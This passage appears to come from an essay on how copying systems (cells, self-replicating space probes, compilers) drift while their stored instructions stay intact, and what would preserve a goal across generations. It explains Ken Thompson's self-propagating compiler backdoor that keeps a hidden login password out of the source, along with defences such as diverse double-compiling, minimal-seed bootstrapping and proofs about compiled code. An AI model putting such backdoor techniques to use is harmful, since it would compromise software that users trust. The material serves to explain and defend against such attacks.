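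To measure accuracy in flies, the researchers used a gene for a light-producing enzyme with a stop codon in front of it. The flies made light only if a ribosome read past the stop codon. These errors increased between day 10 and day 60 in ordinary flies, but not in the mutants. Wrong amino acids, the errors in Orgel's argument, did not increase with age in ordinary flies.

Ribosomes that run past stop codons could also make faulty ribosomal proteins, so the increase in old flies is compatible with some feedback. But ribosomes could get worse for other reasons, such as chemical damage, and the experiment can't distinguish these causes. It is stronger evidence that ordinary translation errors shorten life. They can do so without a runaway, because a steady supply of misfolded proteins can gradually damage a cell even if a is well below 1. Nobody yet knows whether the same substitution would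 lengthen life in mammals.

A recent study, *Nucleolar TFIIE plays a role in ribosomal biogenesis and performance*, does argue for Orgel's theory. Compared with normal cells, cells from patients with the inherited disease trichothiodystrophy made more translation errors and had ribosomal proteins that unfolded more easily. The researchers infer that translation errors had damaged the ribosomes, and they say this revitalizes the error catastrophe theory. Their findings support one step of Orgel's loop, but to show a runaway, they would also have to find the error rate rising from one generation of ribosomes to the next.

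### One gene, two proteins

A change in the interpreter can occasionally repair the effect of a damaged text. In 1961 Luigi Gorini and his colleagues accidentally isolated a bacterium that could not make the amino acid arginine, but grew without it when given streptomycin. *Streptomycin and Misreading of the Genetic Code* recounts that the drug caused the cells to make the enzyme they normally lacked. The mutant gene had not changed, but the ribosomes misread it and sometimes produced a working enzyme. The machine with both its planner and its reward reversed behaved properly for a similar reason.

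Some species have permanently changed what a codon stands for. In most organisms, the codon CUG stands for leucine, but in the yeast *Candida albicans* and many of its relatives, it usually stands for serine. This happens because the transfer RNA that pairs with CUG in these yeasts carries serine about 97% of the time and leucine the rest. Leucine repels water and serine attracts it, so a swap in the core of a protein can stop the protein from folding. To make a jellyfish's fluorescent protein glow in *Candida*, biologists first had to replace CUG in the protein's gene with another leucine codon.

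The yeasts' ancestors survived the switch partly because their genes changed too. Nearly all the old CUG codons mutated into other codons, and most of today's CUGs arose later, in places where serine works. In 2013 Ana Bezerra, Manuel Santos and colleagues gave *Candida* transfer RNAs that restored leucine at up to 98% of CUG positions. The cells survived, though they grew more slowly and developed odd shapes. A cell can therefore tolerate a new meaning for a codon if the codon is rare or mostly occurs where the choice of amino acid matters little.

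Biologists have also changed the code of the bacterium *Escherichia coli* on purpose. In 2019 Jason Chin's group in Cambridge reported building a genome of four million letters with 18,214 codons replaced by synonyms. This removed two of the six serine codons and one of the three stop codons without changing the proteins. In 2021 the group deleted the transfer RNAs and the stop-reading protein that the bacterium no longer needed. Its own genes still worked, but a ribosome would now get stuck on any gene that still contained either of the removed serine codons. The viruses the group tested could no longer multiply in the bacterium, although their genes were intact.

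Akos Nyerges, George Church and colleagues then found viruses in the wild that could still infect the strain. These viruses carry genes for their own transfer RNAs, which supply the part of the interpreter that the bacterium lacks. In 2023 the team reported giving the bacteria transfer RNAs that insert leucine at the two missing serine codons. These outcompeted the viruses' transfer RNAs, so the bacteria made viral proteins with leucine in place of serine, and none of the viruses tested could infect them.

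Two strains from 2025 go further. Chin's group made more than 100,000 codon changes to build a bacterium that uses only 57 of the 64 codons. A team at Yale built a strain called Ochre that needs just one stop codon and can use the other two for amino acids that natural proteins lack. If an ordinary gene ends in one of those two codons, Ochre's ribosomes can add an artificial amino acid there and continue past the proper end. In each of these strains, the checksum on an imported gene would match even though the cell made the wrong protein from it.

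### What holds the natural code in place

The two serine codons that Chin's group removed occur about four times per gene on average. If an ordinary *E. coli* started to read them as leucine, it would change most of its proteins at once, including many of its ribosomal proteins and loading enzymes. Some of the changes would be harmless, but a cell needs hundreds of different proteins to work at the same time, so it would almost certainly die or grow much more slowly than its neighbours. Francis Crick called the code a "frozen accident" in 1968, because even if its assignments arose by chance, changing them later would be too harmful.

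DNA alone doesn't determine which genetic code a cell uses. Bedian considers a primitive cell with two codons and two amino acids. One code assigns amino acid 1 to codon 1 and amino acid 2 to codon 2, and the rival code does the reverse. The cell has genes for two pairs of loading enzymes. If the cell reads the first pair's genes using the first code, it makes enzymes that carry out that code. The second pair's genes do the same for the second code. The same DNA can therefore support two interpreters, each of which makes more of itself.

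Suppose the first pair does 60% of the loading, and an enzyme works only if the cell gets ten particular amino acids right. The chance of making a first-pair enzyme correctly is 0.6¹⁰, or about 0.6%, while for the second pair it is 0.4¹⁰, or about 0.01%. Production favours the first pair by about 58 to 1, so its lead grows until its code dominates. If the second pair starts with 60%, its code dominates instead. Like a majority vote, the process reinforces whichever code is already ahead. It can make a code stable even if the resulting proteins are of no use to the cell.

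Natural selection provides that test from outside the cell. A cell whose genes and protein-making machinery together produce workable proteins leaves descendants, and a cell in which either fails badly leaves fewer or none. Selection doesn't need a checker inside the cell that compares the code with a reference copy and could itself break down. It also acts against faults in parts that no mechanism in the cell checks.

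Selection corrects errors by letting faulty members of a population die out while sound ones replace them, so it requires a large population and does nothing for a single machine with no copies. It also can't remove a fault that every member shares, unless a variant without the fault arises.

Selection preserves viability, the ability to survive and reproduce in a particular environment. It preserves the text and the code only as far as viability depends on them. *Candida* changed both, and its lineage is still thriving. Selection doesn't always favour accuracy either. Nearly all species have the less accurate version of RPS23, even though a single substitution would make it more accurate. The yeast, worms and flies with that substitution lived longer but developed more slowly, and Martinez-Miguel and colleagues expect that faster-growing rivals would soon displace them in the wild. In Wojtyk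 and Goldstein's cultures, selection favoured accuracy because the accurate cells divided more vigorously.

Selection may therefore work against a replicator's stored goal. Suppose a machine spends a tenth of its effort on the goal and the rest on making copies of itself. A fault in one machine's interpreter makes the machine skip the goal, and its descendants inherit the fault. They make ten copies in the time the others make nine. Even if only one machine in a million has the fault at first, the faulty machines will outnumber the rest after about 130 generations, and every one of them may still store the goal without error.

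## Space probes whose factories degrade while the blueprint stays intact

In December 1949, more than three years before biologists learned the structure of DNA, von Neumann explained in a lecture at the University of Illinois how a machine could build a copy of itself. His imaginary machine floats among an unlimited supply of spare parts. It has four components:

- The tape is a chain of rigid pieces that lists, in binary, the steps for building a machine.
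- The constructor reads a tape, gathers the parts and builds the machine.
- The copier duplicates a tape without interpreting it.
- The controller runs the copier and then the constructor, attaches the new tape to the new machine and cuts both loose.

If the tape describes the constructor, copier and controller, they produce a second complete machine with its own tape. Freitas and Merkle (2004), in *Kinematic Self-Replicating Machines*, point out that using the tape twice, once as marks to copy and once as instructions to follow, avoids a paradox. A tape that also had to describe itself would need a description of that description, and so on. Biologists later found the same arrangement in cells, which copy their DNA and also build from it.

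Copying and construction go wrong in different ways. On von Neumann's tape, a side piece attached to the chain stands for 1, and its absence stands for 0. A slightly bent side piece still counts as 1, and the copier attaches a straight one to the new tape. Small flaws therefore disappear with each copy, and an error-correcting code can correct the occasional wrong bit. But a constructor cutting a 20-millimetre-thick shaft might make it 20.003 millimetres thick. It can use a gauge to compare the shaft with the number on the tape, but the gauge is also a manufactured part with flaws. If the shaft goes into a new lathe, that lathe may cut a little less accurately.

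Von Neumann's machine avoids this problem because its parts come ready-made. He admitted that by not asking how to make the parts, he was leaving out half of the problem, perhaps "the more important half".

### A lineage that runs down

Kowald's paper on von Neumann probes covers that missing half. He wanted to explain why nobody has found an alien probe in the solar system. This is a version of the Fermi paradox, the puzzle of why humans see no sign of aliens if intelligent life is common. Even at 1% of the speed of light, self-copying probes could reach the whole galaxy within a few million years, so a single ancient civilization could have sent them everywhere.

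Kowald suggests that probes suffer from the runaway errors that Orgel described in cells. A probe's machines cut, weigh, solder and weld with limited accuracy, and they build the machines that will build the next probe. The probes can deteriorate "without a single bit being changed" in their computers.

Nobody knows how such a factory would work in detail, so he illustrates the idea with what he calls a toy model:

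S(n) = qⁿ

T(n) = k/(S(n) − Sd)

S(n) is how well a probe of generation n works, where 1 is perfect, and q is the share of function that survives each copying. T(n) is the time replication takes, which depends on an overall speed k and on Sd, the level of function at which replication stops. Kowald sets q = 0.95, k = 425 and Sd = 0.1.

In the first generation, S is 0.95 and replication takes 425/(0.95 − 0.1) = 500 years. In the second, S is 0.95² = 0.9025 and the time rises to 425/0.8025 = 530 years. In the third, S is 0.857 and the time is 561 years. The delay grows slowly at first, then very fast as S approaches 0.1:

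| Generation | Function left | Replication time (years) | Distance from home (light years) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 95% | 500 | 5 |
| 3 | 86% | 561 | 15 |
| 20 | 36% | 1,644 | 100 |
| 40 | 13% | 14,900 | 200 |
| 44 | 10.5% | 91,000 | 220 |
| 45 | 9.9% | never finishes | – |

If stars are five light years apart, each trip takes another 500 years. The probes then cover the first 100 light years in 29,000 years and the next 100 in another 114,000. Kowald estimates that they can spread no further than 225 light years, in a galaxy about 100,000 light years across. Without the decline, they would have covered those 225 light years in 45,000 years.

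### How much wear a copy inherits

In this model, every value of q below 1 leads to collapse, because each probe starts with all of its parent's loss of function and then adds its own. Kowald raises this as an objection himself and replies that he meant only to show what a catastrophe looks like once it is under way.

To relax that assumption, let L = 1 − S be the function a probe has lost, and let h be the share of this loss that its offspring inherits. If copying still removes 5% of whatever function remains, the offspring's loss is

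L′ = 1 − 0.95(1 − hL) = 0.05 + 0.95hL

This is Orgel's equation for ribosomes, with 0.95h as the strength of the feedback. In Kowald's model, h is 1, and L climbs toward 0.05/(1 − 0.95) = 1, a total loss. If h is 0.5, L settles at 0.05/0.525, or about 9.5%, and each generation then takes 528 years to replicate. If h is 0.99, the probes keep 16% of their function and replicate forever, taking about 7,100 years each time. The lineage dies out only if offspring inherit more than about 99.4% of the loss.

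How many of a factory's flaws its copies inherit depends largely on what the factory measures its parts against. Chirikjian (2022), in *Entropy, Symmetry, and the Difficulty of Self-Replication*, describes a factory that makes a casting from a mould, a new mould from that casting, and so on. Each step adds random flaws to the earlier ones. He suggests using symmetry as a parity check. If a wheel should be round, a dent shows up as one radius shorter than the others, and the factory can correct it. This check misses any flaw that affects all sides equally, such as a round wheel being 1% too small.

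A faulty gauge can produce this kind of flaw. In an example from *The Error Correction Recursion Problem*, a parent's length sensor reads 1% high, and the parent uses it to calibrate its offspring's sensor. If the offspring trims each part until its sensor shows the right length, the part will be about 1% too short, not 1% too large as the essay says. Every part will still pass inspection. If each generation added another 1% to the error, parts would shrink to 64% of their proper length by generation 45.

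The essay's remedy is to calibrate against physical constants, as metrologists do. Since 2019, constants have defined all the base units of the international system. A second is 9,192,631,770 cycles of the radiation from a particular transition in caesium atoms, and a metre is the distance light travels in 1/299,792,458 of a second. A probe can keep both numbers on its tape, protected by an error-correcting code, and caesium and light behave the same way at every star. If the probe builds a clock and times a pulse of light, its metre doesn't depend on its parent's ruler. Each calibration will still be slightly off, but the errors no longer add up, so if every generation can calibrate to within 1%, generation 45 will be within 1% too.

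The calibrating instruments then become part of the trusted base. If a defective counter misses one cycle in a hundred, the probe's second and metre both come out 1% too long. Another standard that shares few parts with the first, such as the spacing of atoms in a crystal, would expose the error.

A tool also doesn't have to be less accurate than the tool that made it. Machinists have long made flat metal plates by rubbing three rough ones together in alternating pairs. Two plates can fit each other perfectly if one is hollow and the other domed, but three can all fit one another only if all are flat.

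Alex Ellery, an engineer who works on self-copying machines, has answered Kowald twice. *Self-replicating probes are imminent* (Ellery, 2022) treats the catastrophe as a build-up of mutations and proposes to prevent it with error-correcting codes. These codes would protect the blueprint, which already stays intact in Kowald's argument. *Technosignatures of Self-Replicating Probes in the Solar System* (Ellery, 2025) repeats this answer but adds one sentence suggesting that precision measurement and calibration could maintain the quality of manufacturing. This suggestion does address Kowald's argument, but its only reference is a popular history of precision engineering.

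### Who would pay for a lasting probe

Kowald grants that engineers could in principle build a probe that copies itself indefinitely, as cells do, but he argues that no civilization would have a reason to. Greater accuracy means rejecting more parts and building more inspection equipment, which slows replication. Even people who had abolished ageing would live only about 1,000 years on average before disease or an accident killed them, and he takes a few thousand years as the upper limit for any intelligent species. Since reaching stars 200 light years away takes 40,000 years even without decline, the builders would choose faster replication and let the lineage die out far from home.

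In Kowald's model, choosing speed gives only a temporary lead. If a more careful factory takes 600 years for every replication but never degrades, its probes start out behind Kowald's but overtake them in the eighth generation, after about 9,000 years and 40 light years from home. That may be too late to interest builders who plan only a few thousand years ahead.

A lineage of probes that breaks down after 45 generations would defeat the purpose of a system built to keep its goals for millions of years, such as the institution in the lock-in proposal. An institution staffed by AI systems also has no natural lifespan to limit its planning, so Kowald's argument about motive doesn't apply to it. Such a system could still be short of resources. If it had rivals, their faster and less careful probes could claim the nearest stars first, and this pressure might push it to accept lower accuracy too.

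To explain the Fermi paradox, the argument also has to hold for every civilization in the galaxy, because a single one that wanted lasting probes and could build them would be enough to fill it.

### Probes that keep working but do something else

Kowald's model uses a single number for how well a probe works, so it covers only breakdown. He assumes that probes "will never change their minds or question their mission". But a probe could also drift so that it acts differently on arrival but can still travel and copy itself.

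Von Neumann let the tape of his self-reproducing machine describe an extra device, D, which the machine builds along with each copy of itself. In a probe, D could be the equipment that pursues the stored goal. He considered what happens if one randomly chosen element changes. A change in the constructor, copier or controller usually stops the machine from reproducing. A change in the part of the tape that describes them usually makes the next generation sterile. But if the change is in the description of D, the machine reproduces normally and all its descendants build the altered device.

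An error-correcting code can repair such a change on the tape, but it can't stop a constructor with a bad tool from building D incorrectly from a perfect tape. If the tool's flaw passes from parent to offspring and affects nothing needed for reproduction, every later generation will build D incorrectly too.

Suppose again that the stored goal gives option A a score of 12 and option B a score of 5. A probe turns the two scores into voltages, amplifies each one and picks the option with the higher voltage. The amplifier for A loses 5% of its strength with each generation, the same rate as in Kowald's model, while the amplifier for B stays accurate. In generation 17, the voltage for A is 12 × 0.95¹⁷ = 5.02, and the probe still picks A. In generation 18 it is 4.77, and the probe picks B. Under Kowald's assumptions, a generation-18 probe still has 40% of its function, and its descendants can go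 on for another 26 generations. All of them will pick B, even though their stored scores will still pass the checksum.

Ellery's design would be vulnerable to this kind of drift. He proposes computers made of vacuum tubes, which need only a handful of materials, because making chips requires very strict conditions. Since tubes are bulky, he would arrange them as analogue neural networks, in which the strength of a connection is a physical quantity such as a resistance. A manufacturing error therefore directly changes the computation, while a digital circuit would remove most small deviations at each step. Read-only storage doesn't keep resistor values from drifting between generations, although Ellery states that a probe whose AI is in read-only form "cannot deviate from its programmed instructions".

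In a lineage meant to preserve a goal, a probe that malfunctions but keeps copying itself is more dangerous than one that breaks down and stops. A probe with a faulty D makes as many copies as before, and perhaps more if it skips its work. Calibration helps only with the quantities engineers thought to measure.

Known-answer tests could catch much of the rest. The essay on error correction proposes that new probes replicate only if they pass a thorough set of tests, and that the factory recycle the others. How soon the tests catch a fault depends heavily on the cases chosen. The fading amplifier passes a test with scores of 12 and 5 until generation 18, but it fails one with scores of 12 and 11 in generation 2, because 12 × 0.95² is only 10.8.

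### Making precise instruments from rock

*The Error Correction Recursion Problem* roughly estimates the accuracy a probe needs. A probe with 10,000 components and 100 specifications for each has a million specifications to meet. If it makes two copies of itself, at least half of all copies must be sound for the lineage to continue. If any error is fatal, this allows about 0.7 errors per million specifications. Making ten copies raises the allowance to only 2.3. Inspection helps much more. If it catches 99% of errors before assembly, the factory can make 70 per million, though this again depends on accurate gauges.

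According to the essay, metal 3D printers are accurate to within 0.1 to 0.5 millimetres, which is enough for frames but not for precision mechanisms. Ellery's group is building a printer with a milling head to finish surfaces. By 2022 the group had printed the parts of a working electric motor, but people still did some of the assembly, and the group had not yet printed any vacuum tubes. Ellery started from the RepRap, a 3D printer that can make many of its own plastic parts. The paper *RepRap* distinguishes replication, which must meet specified tolerances, from self-reproduction, which produces an approximate copy that may contain significant errors.

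Ellery calculates that 24 generations would produce 424 billion probes, enough in number for the whole galaxy. Drift would have little time to build up over so few generations, and even at Kowald's rate the last one would keep 29% of its function. But Ellery assumes trips of about ten light years, so 24 generations would get only 240 light years from home. Crossing the galaxy would take about 10,000 generations.

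Marinko (2026), in *A Metallurgist's Doubts About Self-Replicating Probes*, questions whether the factory could work at all. On Earth, metalworkers concentrate ore using gravity, water and air, which an asteroid largely lacks. They smelt it in furnaces with heat-resistant linings, and making a lining takes another furnace. Marinko knows of no study that works through this loop step by step. Ellery does give chemical reactions for extracting metals and silicon from asteroid minerals, and he proposes glass, ceramics and silicone for wire insulation, one of Marinko's concerns. Marinko accepts that physics doesn't forbid such a factory.

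A 1980 NASA study assumed that a self-copying factory could make roughly 90 to 96% of its own components and would get the rest from home. Marinko notes that the rest are the hardest to make, including semiconductors, precision bearings and sensors. This is his most serious point for calibration, because a probe needs the same kinds of parts to check its own work.

Chirikjian would send such parts, which engineers call "vitamins", from home. A gauge made at home carries no copying errors, but it wears out, and a probe that leaves with 1,000 sets of them can equip at most 1,000 descendants. That would satisfy Chirikjian, who thinks even a 10- to 100-fold multiplication would be tremendous. He doubts that any error correction could stop self-copying machines from getting worse over the generations. He gives no calculation for this, and in Orgel's equation the decline can level off.

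Gauges can also age and go wrong during the voyage, even if nobody copies them. Marinko points out that engineers have only about 50 years of experience with machines in deep space, mainly from the Voyager probes, while an interstellar trip could take tens of thousands of years. Over that time, radiation damages materials, atoms migrate through solder joints, and tin grows fine whiskers that can short-circuit electronics. The repair equipment ages too. A probe could replace its worn gauges on arrival if enough of its tools still worked, but nobody has yet built a factory that makes precise instruments from raw rock, so nobody knows how much wear a real probe would pass on.

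## Compilers that alter programs while the source code stays the same

Programmers write source code in a language such as C, and a compiler translates it into an executable, which contains the numeric instructions that a processor carries out. A compiler is also a program, so its own source code has to be translated too. Most compilers are translated by their own previous version, much as a factory might build the next factory.

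A language's first compiler has to be built without an existing compiler for that language, for example with a compiler for another language or from instructions written by hand. Once it works, its developers often rewrite it in the language it translates. They can then do all their work in one language, and every rebuild tests the compiler on a large real program. From then on, each new version of the compiler is compiled by an earlier one.

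People usually read a program's source code to learn what it does, and they may store a checksum to detect changes to the code, but neither step tests whether the compiler translates it correctly.

### A number that exists only in the compiled compiler

Ken Thompson, a co-creator of the Unix operating system, explained the danger in his Turing Award lecture, *Reflections on Trusting Trust* (1984). He started with a harmless example. C programmers type \n for the character that starts a new line. The C compiler is itself written in C, and its source code has a passage that amounts to "where the programmer typed \n, put the character \n". The character's number, 10, is in the compiled compiler but not in that passage. When the compiled compiler translates the passage, it inserts the number into the next compiled compiler.

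Thompson then showed how such a number gets into the compiler. Suppose programmers want \v to stand for the vertical tab, character number 11. If they write the new passage in the same style, the old compiler rejects it, because \v has no meaning yet. So they write 11 in the source, compile it once and install the result. They can then replace the 11 with \v. The source no longer contains the number, but each compiled compiler inserts it into the next one it compiles.

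Suppose a memory fault flips one bit of that number in a compiled compiler, turning 11 (1011) into 9 (1001), the ordinary tab. The compiler then translates \v as 9 in every program, including its own source, so its successors inherit the error even though the fault was transient. Restoring the source from a clean backup changes nothing, because the source never contained the error. One source can thus support two compilers that each reproduce themselves, just as the same DNA could support two self-reproducing codes in Bedian's model of the genetic code.

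Leaving the 11 in the source would move the problem to how the compiler reads numbers. To read a written number, a compiler typically multiplies what it has so far by 10 and adds the next digit. A faulty compiler that multiplied by 8 would read the "10" in the source code for this step as 1 × 8 + 0 = 8, and would build a successor that also multiplies by 8. In practice this fault would soon be noticed, because most other numbers in the source would be wrong too.

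In his main example, Thompson deliberately altered a compiler so that, when it compiled the Unix login program, the result also accepted a password he knew. A second alteration made the compiler insert both alterations whenever it compiled its own source. After compiling this version once, he could delete the alterations from the source, and the login program would stay compromised "with no trace in source anywhere". He had read of the possibility in an Air Force report, which Wheeler (2009) identifies in *Fully Countering Trusting Trust through Diverse Double-Compiling* as Karger and Schell's 1974 study of the Multics operating system.

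The alteration is inherited through the interpreter alone. An altered compiler copies its alteration digitally, so the thousandth generation works as well as the first. Kowald's space probes, by contrast, decline because a worn lathe builds a slightly worse lathe, and eventually the lineage stops.

The obvious test is to have the compiler translate its own source and compare the result with itself. A sound compiler passes, but so does one with a 9 in place of the 11, because it reproduces the 9. According to a set of notes titled *Trusting Trust*, Thompson has confirmed that he tried the attack inside his organization, and a colleague noticed that the compiler grew by one byte each time it compiled itself. His colleagues rebuilt it from assembly language, a readable form of machine instructions, and so removed the alteration without knowing it existed. The security expert Bruce Schneier,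 however, writes in *Countering "Trusting Trust"* that the victims never noticed, even when they inspected the executables, because the compiler had also altered the inspection tool. If the notes are right, the rebuild worked because it bypassed the altered compiler.

### Building the compiler twice

David A. Wheeler turned that kind of rebuild into a systematic test, which he calls diverse double-compiling. He credits Henry Spencer with first posting the idea. The test needs an independent compiler for the same language. Call the source code S, the suspect executable A and the independent compiler T. In the simplest case, where A was supposedly built from S by a copy of itself, the steps are:

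1. Compile S with T. Call the result X.
2. Compile S with X. Call the result Y.
3. Compare Y with A, bit for bit.

X won't match A, even if both are sound, because T and A may use different instructions for the same task. For example, one might double a number by adding it to itself and the other by shifting its bits. But X and A are both translations of S, so they should produce the same output when given the same source. Y should therefore match A exactly.

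Suppose A contains the 9. T has the correct 11, so X translates \v as 11, and so Y contains 11. Everything else in Y matches A, and the comparison finds the one byte that differs. Thompson's alterations would show up too, since T presumably would not insert them into X.

If an older version built A, the tester uses that version's source in the first step and A's own source in the second. Wheeler proved, with the help of an automated theorem prover, that a match means A corresponds to its source. This holds if T translates the first source correctly and that source describes a compiler that correctly translates the second. Wheeler also proved that if nothing is corrupt, the two executables will always match, as long as the compiler is deterministic, meaning that the same input always gives the same output. A compiler that writes the current time into its output is not deterministic.

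T can be slow and even have serious bugs, as long as none of them affects the translation of this source in the same way as A's fault. If T has an unrelated fault that does affect the result, the comparison will probably fail, and the engineers will waste time on a false alarm. A mismatch shows that something is wrong with at least one of the compilers or with the test setup, but it doesn't show which.

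Wheeler tried the method on four compilers: a small C compiler, two Lisp compilers, and GCC, a large C compiler widely used in industry. One of the Lisp compilers contained a deliberate alteration of the kind Thompson described, and the method exposed it. Testing the small C compiler also uncovered ordinary problems, including a defect in how it converted 8-bit values. Many attempts with GCC failed, and Wheeler and a colleague had to work out why each one failed before they got a working comparison.

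The method tests only whether A matches its source. If a programmer writes "less" for "greater" in S, then A, X and Y will all contain the mistake and the test will pass, so somebody still has to read S. Testers must also trust the computer that runs the test. On a security mailing list, Evron (2009) remarked that the chain of trust continues below the compiler until people take something on blind faith. Wheeler replied that testers can widen the word "compiler" to include other components. The test then covers more of the chain, but each added component needs an independent counterpart.

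### Starting from 357 bytes

Another approach avoids inherited executables almost entirely. It starts with a program small enough for a person to check every byte, uses that program to build a slightly more capable one, and repeats the process until it produces a modern compiler.

Guix, a system for installing and building free software, used to start from about 250 megabytes of ready-made executables. Its manual says that auditing or even inspecting them was next to impossible. The developers later cut the collection to about 60 megabytes. They then announced in *The Full-Source Bootstrap* that the builds of more than 22,000 software packages started from a single program of 357 bytes.

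That program, hex0, reads pairs of hexadecimal digits, ignores any comments and writes out the corresponding bytes. Its own source is a file of such digits, so Guix can treat the executable as source code because both represent the same bytes. Someone with a table of the instruction set could translate all 714 digits by hand. The reversed comparison from the beginning of the report would appear in this notation as 7E instead of 7F, and no compiler is involved in turning those digits into the bytes that the processor runs.

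Hex0 builds hex1, which is slightly more convenient. Further small tools follow, then a simple C compiler and, after several more steps, GCC. Each program is built from human-readable source by an executable from an earlier step.

According to the GNU project, this chain was completed during the development of Guix 1.5. The manual describes it for 32-bit and 64-bit Linux on x86 processors. Other processors need their own first program, because hex0 consists of one processor family's instructions. In a proposed change to Guix, Nieuwenhuizen (2022) listed a 526-byte version for 64-bit Arm processors and a 250-byte version for a simple machine called Knight.

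The small seed makes an audit possible, but reviewers still have to read the source of every step, including several compilers that exist only to build the next one. These programs also need an operating system to run on, and the core of the one Guix uses takes up about 25 megabytes, some 70,000 times as much as the seed. The people who work on the seed programs would eventually like to run them directly on the hardware, which would remove the dependency on an operating system but not on the processor.

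The two methods work well together because a compiler built up from hex0 has an ancestry separate from GCC's and can therefore serve as T in Wheeler's test.

### Proving what the machine code does

Both methods are meant to show that an executable matches its source. A mathematical proof can go further and show that a program does what its designers specified. People write such proofs in a formal language, and a proof checker such as Rocq, HOL4 or Lean verifies every step.

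Thompson's problem also arises with a compiler that has been proved correct. The proof covers the compiler's source code, but the processor runs a compiled version of that code. If an unverified compiler produces that version, it can introduce a fault that the proof doesn't cover.

The developers of CakeML, a programming language with a verified compiler, solved this by running the compiler inside the proof checker. They defined it as a mathematical function, compile, and proved that its output always behaves as the input program should, unless the computer runs out of memory. Next, they produced a version of the compiler in CakeML itself, and had HOL4 work out, by logical steps alone, what compile gives for that program. The result is a theorem of the form

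compile(compiler's source) = these bytes

The correctness theorem applies to every program, including the compiler itself, so the bytes produced by compiling it behave as the verified compiler should. No other compiler translated them, so a Thompson-style alteration would have had to pass as a valid step in a logical proof.

HOL4 still depends on an ordinary compiler, and a fault in that compiler could in principle cause HOL4 to accept a false proof step. The CakeML team reduced this risk by also verifying the core of a proof checker designed to run on CakeML.

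The best-known verified operating system kernel, the central program that gives other programs access to memory and devices, is seL4. *AI Could Make Formal Verification Economically Viable at Scale* (2025) puts the effort at 20 person-years and 200,000 lines of proof for 8,700 lines of C. The original proof covered the C source and assumed that the compiler, the hardware and some of the low-level code were correct. Later work extended the proof to compiled versions of the kernel.

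*Extending concurrent separation logic to the hardware level* (Kaashoek and Zeldovich, 2026) proves a theorem about the exact bytes that a compiler produced for xv6, a small Unix-like kernel used for teaching. The compiler doesn't need to be trustworthy, because if it had altered the kernel in a way that violated the theorem, no valid proof would exist. The theorem implies that if a user types a command to print "hello world", the system can print only "hello world", barring errors such as a lack of memory.

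The proof still depends on the proof checker and on a model of the computer, which describes what each instruction does and how the memory and devices respond. If the model is wrong, the chip can behave differently from what was proved, even if the proof has no errors. Kaashoek and Zeldovich used the official model of RISC-V, an open instruction set, and found a bug in it. They found another bug in the software that translates the model for use in Lean, and 11 in xv6 itself.

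Their theorem also assumes that each time the machine starts, its memory holds exactly the bytes of the kernel they studied. Error correction is designed to guarantee this. A hash can confirm that the bytes are correct, but the proof is still needed to establish what they will do on a processor that matches the model. If a user overwrites the file that contains the shell (the program that reads commands), the theorem no longer specifies what appears on the screen, even after a restart.

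### How AI has changed the cost

Kaashoek and Zeldovich had AI agents write most of the proof, which took 102 days, including developing the method. In October 2026, the AI company Anthropic and its partner Theorem reported a much broader project, in which Anthropic's model Claude proved security properties of compiled code from 123 open-source libraries (Anthropic, *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale*, 2026).

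The project started from existing fuzz tests, which run a program on huge numbers of generated inputs to see whether any makes it crash. Claude turned the tests into theorems about all inputs smaller than 64 megabytes. The number of such inputs has more than 150 million digits, so testing could never cover them all. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Details Claude's No-Crash Proofs for 239 Fuzz-Test Entry Points* (2026) reports that the work took a few weeks and that Rocq checked the proofs. Smith's *Claude Writes 180 Million Lines of Proofs* (2026) gives their total length, and the Russian news site OpenNET (2026) reports an average of about 600,000 lines for an executable of 18,000 instructions.

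| Project | What the proof shows | Lines of proof | Effort |
|---|---|---|---|
| seL4 | The kernel does what its specification says | 200,000 | 20 person-years |
| xv6 | The kernel stays sound, and certain commands give the right output | 1.6 million | 102 days |
| 123 libraries | 239 test programs never crash on inputs under 64 MB | 180 million | A few weeks |

The two xv6 researchers spent less than seven person-months, even if they worked on nothing else for all 102 days, while seL4, a kernel of similar size, took 240. The agents' proof is much longer, with about 240 lines for each line of kernel source compared with seL4's 23, but that matters little if nobody has to read it. Kleppmann's *Prediction* (2025) argues that an AI can safely write nonsense in a proof, because the checker will reject it and make the AI try again. Checkers are small programs, and people can run several on the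 same proof. Novaknown's *Machines Verify Claude's Riemann Hypothesis Proof That No Human Has Read* (2026) reports that six checkers accepted the proof, which is 17.4 million lines long. Comparing independent checkers follows the same logic as Wheeler's test with independent compilers.

The figures for the libraries and for seL4 aren't directly comparable, because never crashing is a much weaker property than meeting a specification. The machine that picks option B because of a flipped comparison reads both scores, makes its choice and exits normally, so it would satisfy a theorem of the kind proved for the libraries. To rule out the flipped comparison, somebody has to specify that the program must pick the option with the higher score, and then prove that it does.

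The statement being proved can be wrong. Novaknown reports that when OpenAI released hundreds of AI-written mathematics papers in October 2026, about 38 of 290 machine-checked files did not state the theorem that the paper claimed. Tolmach and Klaus (2026) argue in *The proof is in the spec* that as proofs become easier to produce, the hard part becomes choosing the right specification, model and assumptions. For a stored goal, this is the old problem of saying what the goal means, which AI agents that write proofs don't solve.

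Parts of the interpreter can also lie outside the proof. *Lean proved this program was correct; then I found a bug* (2026) discusses a compression program that AI agents wrote and verified in Lean. In 105 million test runs, the program's own code had no memory errors. Both bugs that turned up were in places the proofs didn't cover, and one was in Lean's runtime, the supporting software that every compiled Lean program uses.

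Proofs about complete executables shrink that gap. The security firm Zellic has published one for an ordinary Linux program on x86, including the standard library it relies on. Leip (2026), in *Announcing Zellic's and V12's Work on x86 Binary Formal Verification*, notes that working on the executable removes the need to trust the compiler, but that x86 is much harder to model than RISC-V. The proof therefore relies more on the x86 model being correct.

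### An independent compiler far from home

A space probe that never rebuilds its software can avoid most of this. It can store the compiled compiler as data, protect it with an error-correcting code and a hash, and give each offspring an exact copy. The hash check would then detect the flipped bit that turned 11 into 9. It would not detect alterations made before launch, and the method works only while the offspring's processors use the same instruction set. A probe that must redesign its processors to suit local materials, or an AI system that improves its own software, will need to compile programs again.

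A probe's relatives might supply a compiler for Wheeler's test. If a compiler picks up a fault in generation 30 of one lineage, a cousin whose branch split off in generation 25 won't have inherited it. If the cousin is five light years away, a request and a reply take ten years, which is short compared with the 500 years or more that Kowald's probes need to replicate. But the cousins share every fault from before the split. A mistake or an alteration already present in the first probe when it left home would be in all of them, so the test would not detect it.

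The makers could solve this before launch by including a second compiler, written by different people and built with a separate chain of tools. It would take up almost no storage, and it could be slow, since the probe would use it only for tests. But if the probe ever rebuilt the second compiler with the first, perhaps to adapt it to a new processor, an alteration in the first could spread to the second, and later comparisons might no longer reveal it. To prevent this, the probe would have to rebuild the second compiler from its own seed, something like hex0, and keep its tools separate from the first compiler's throughout the mission.

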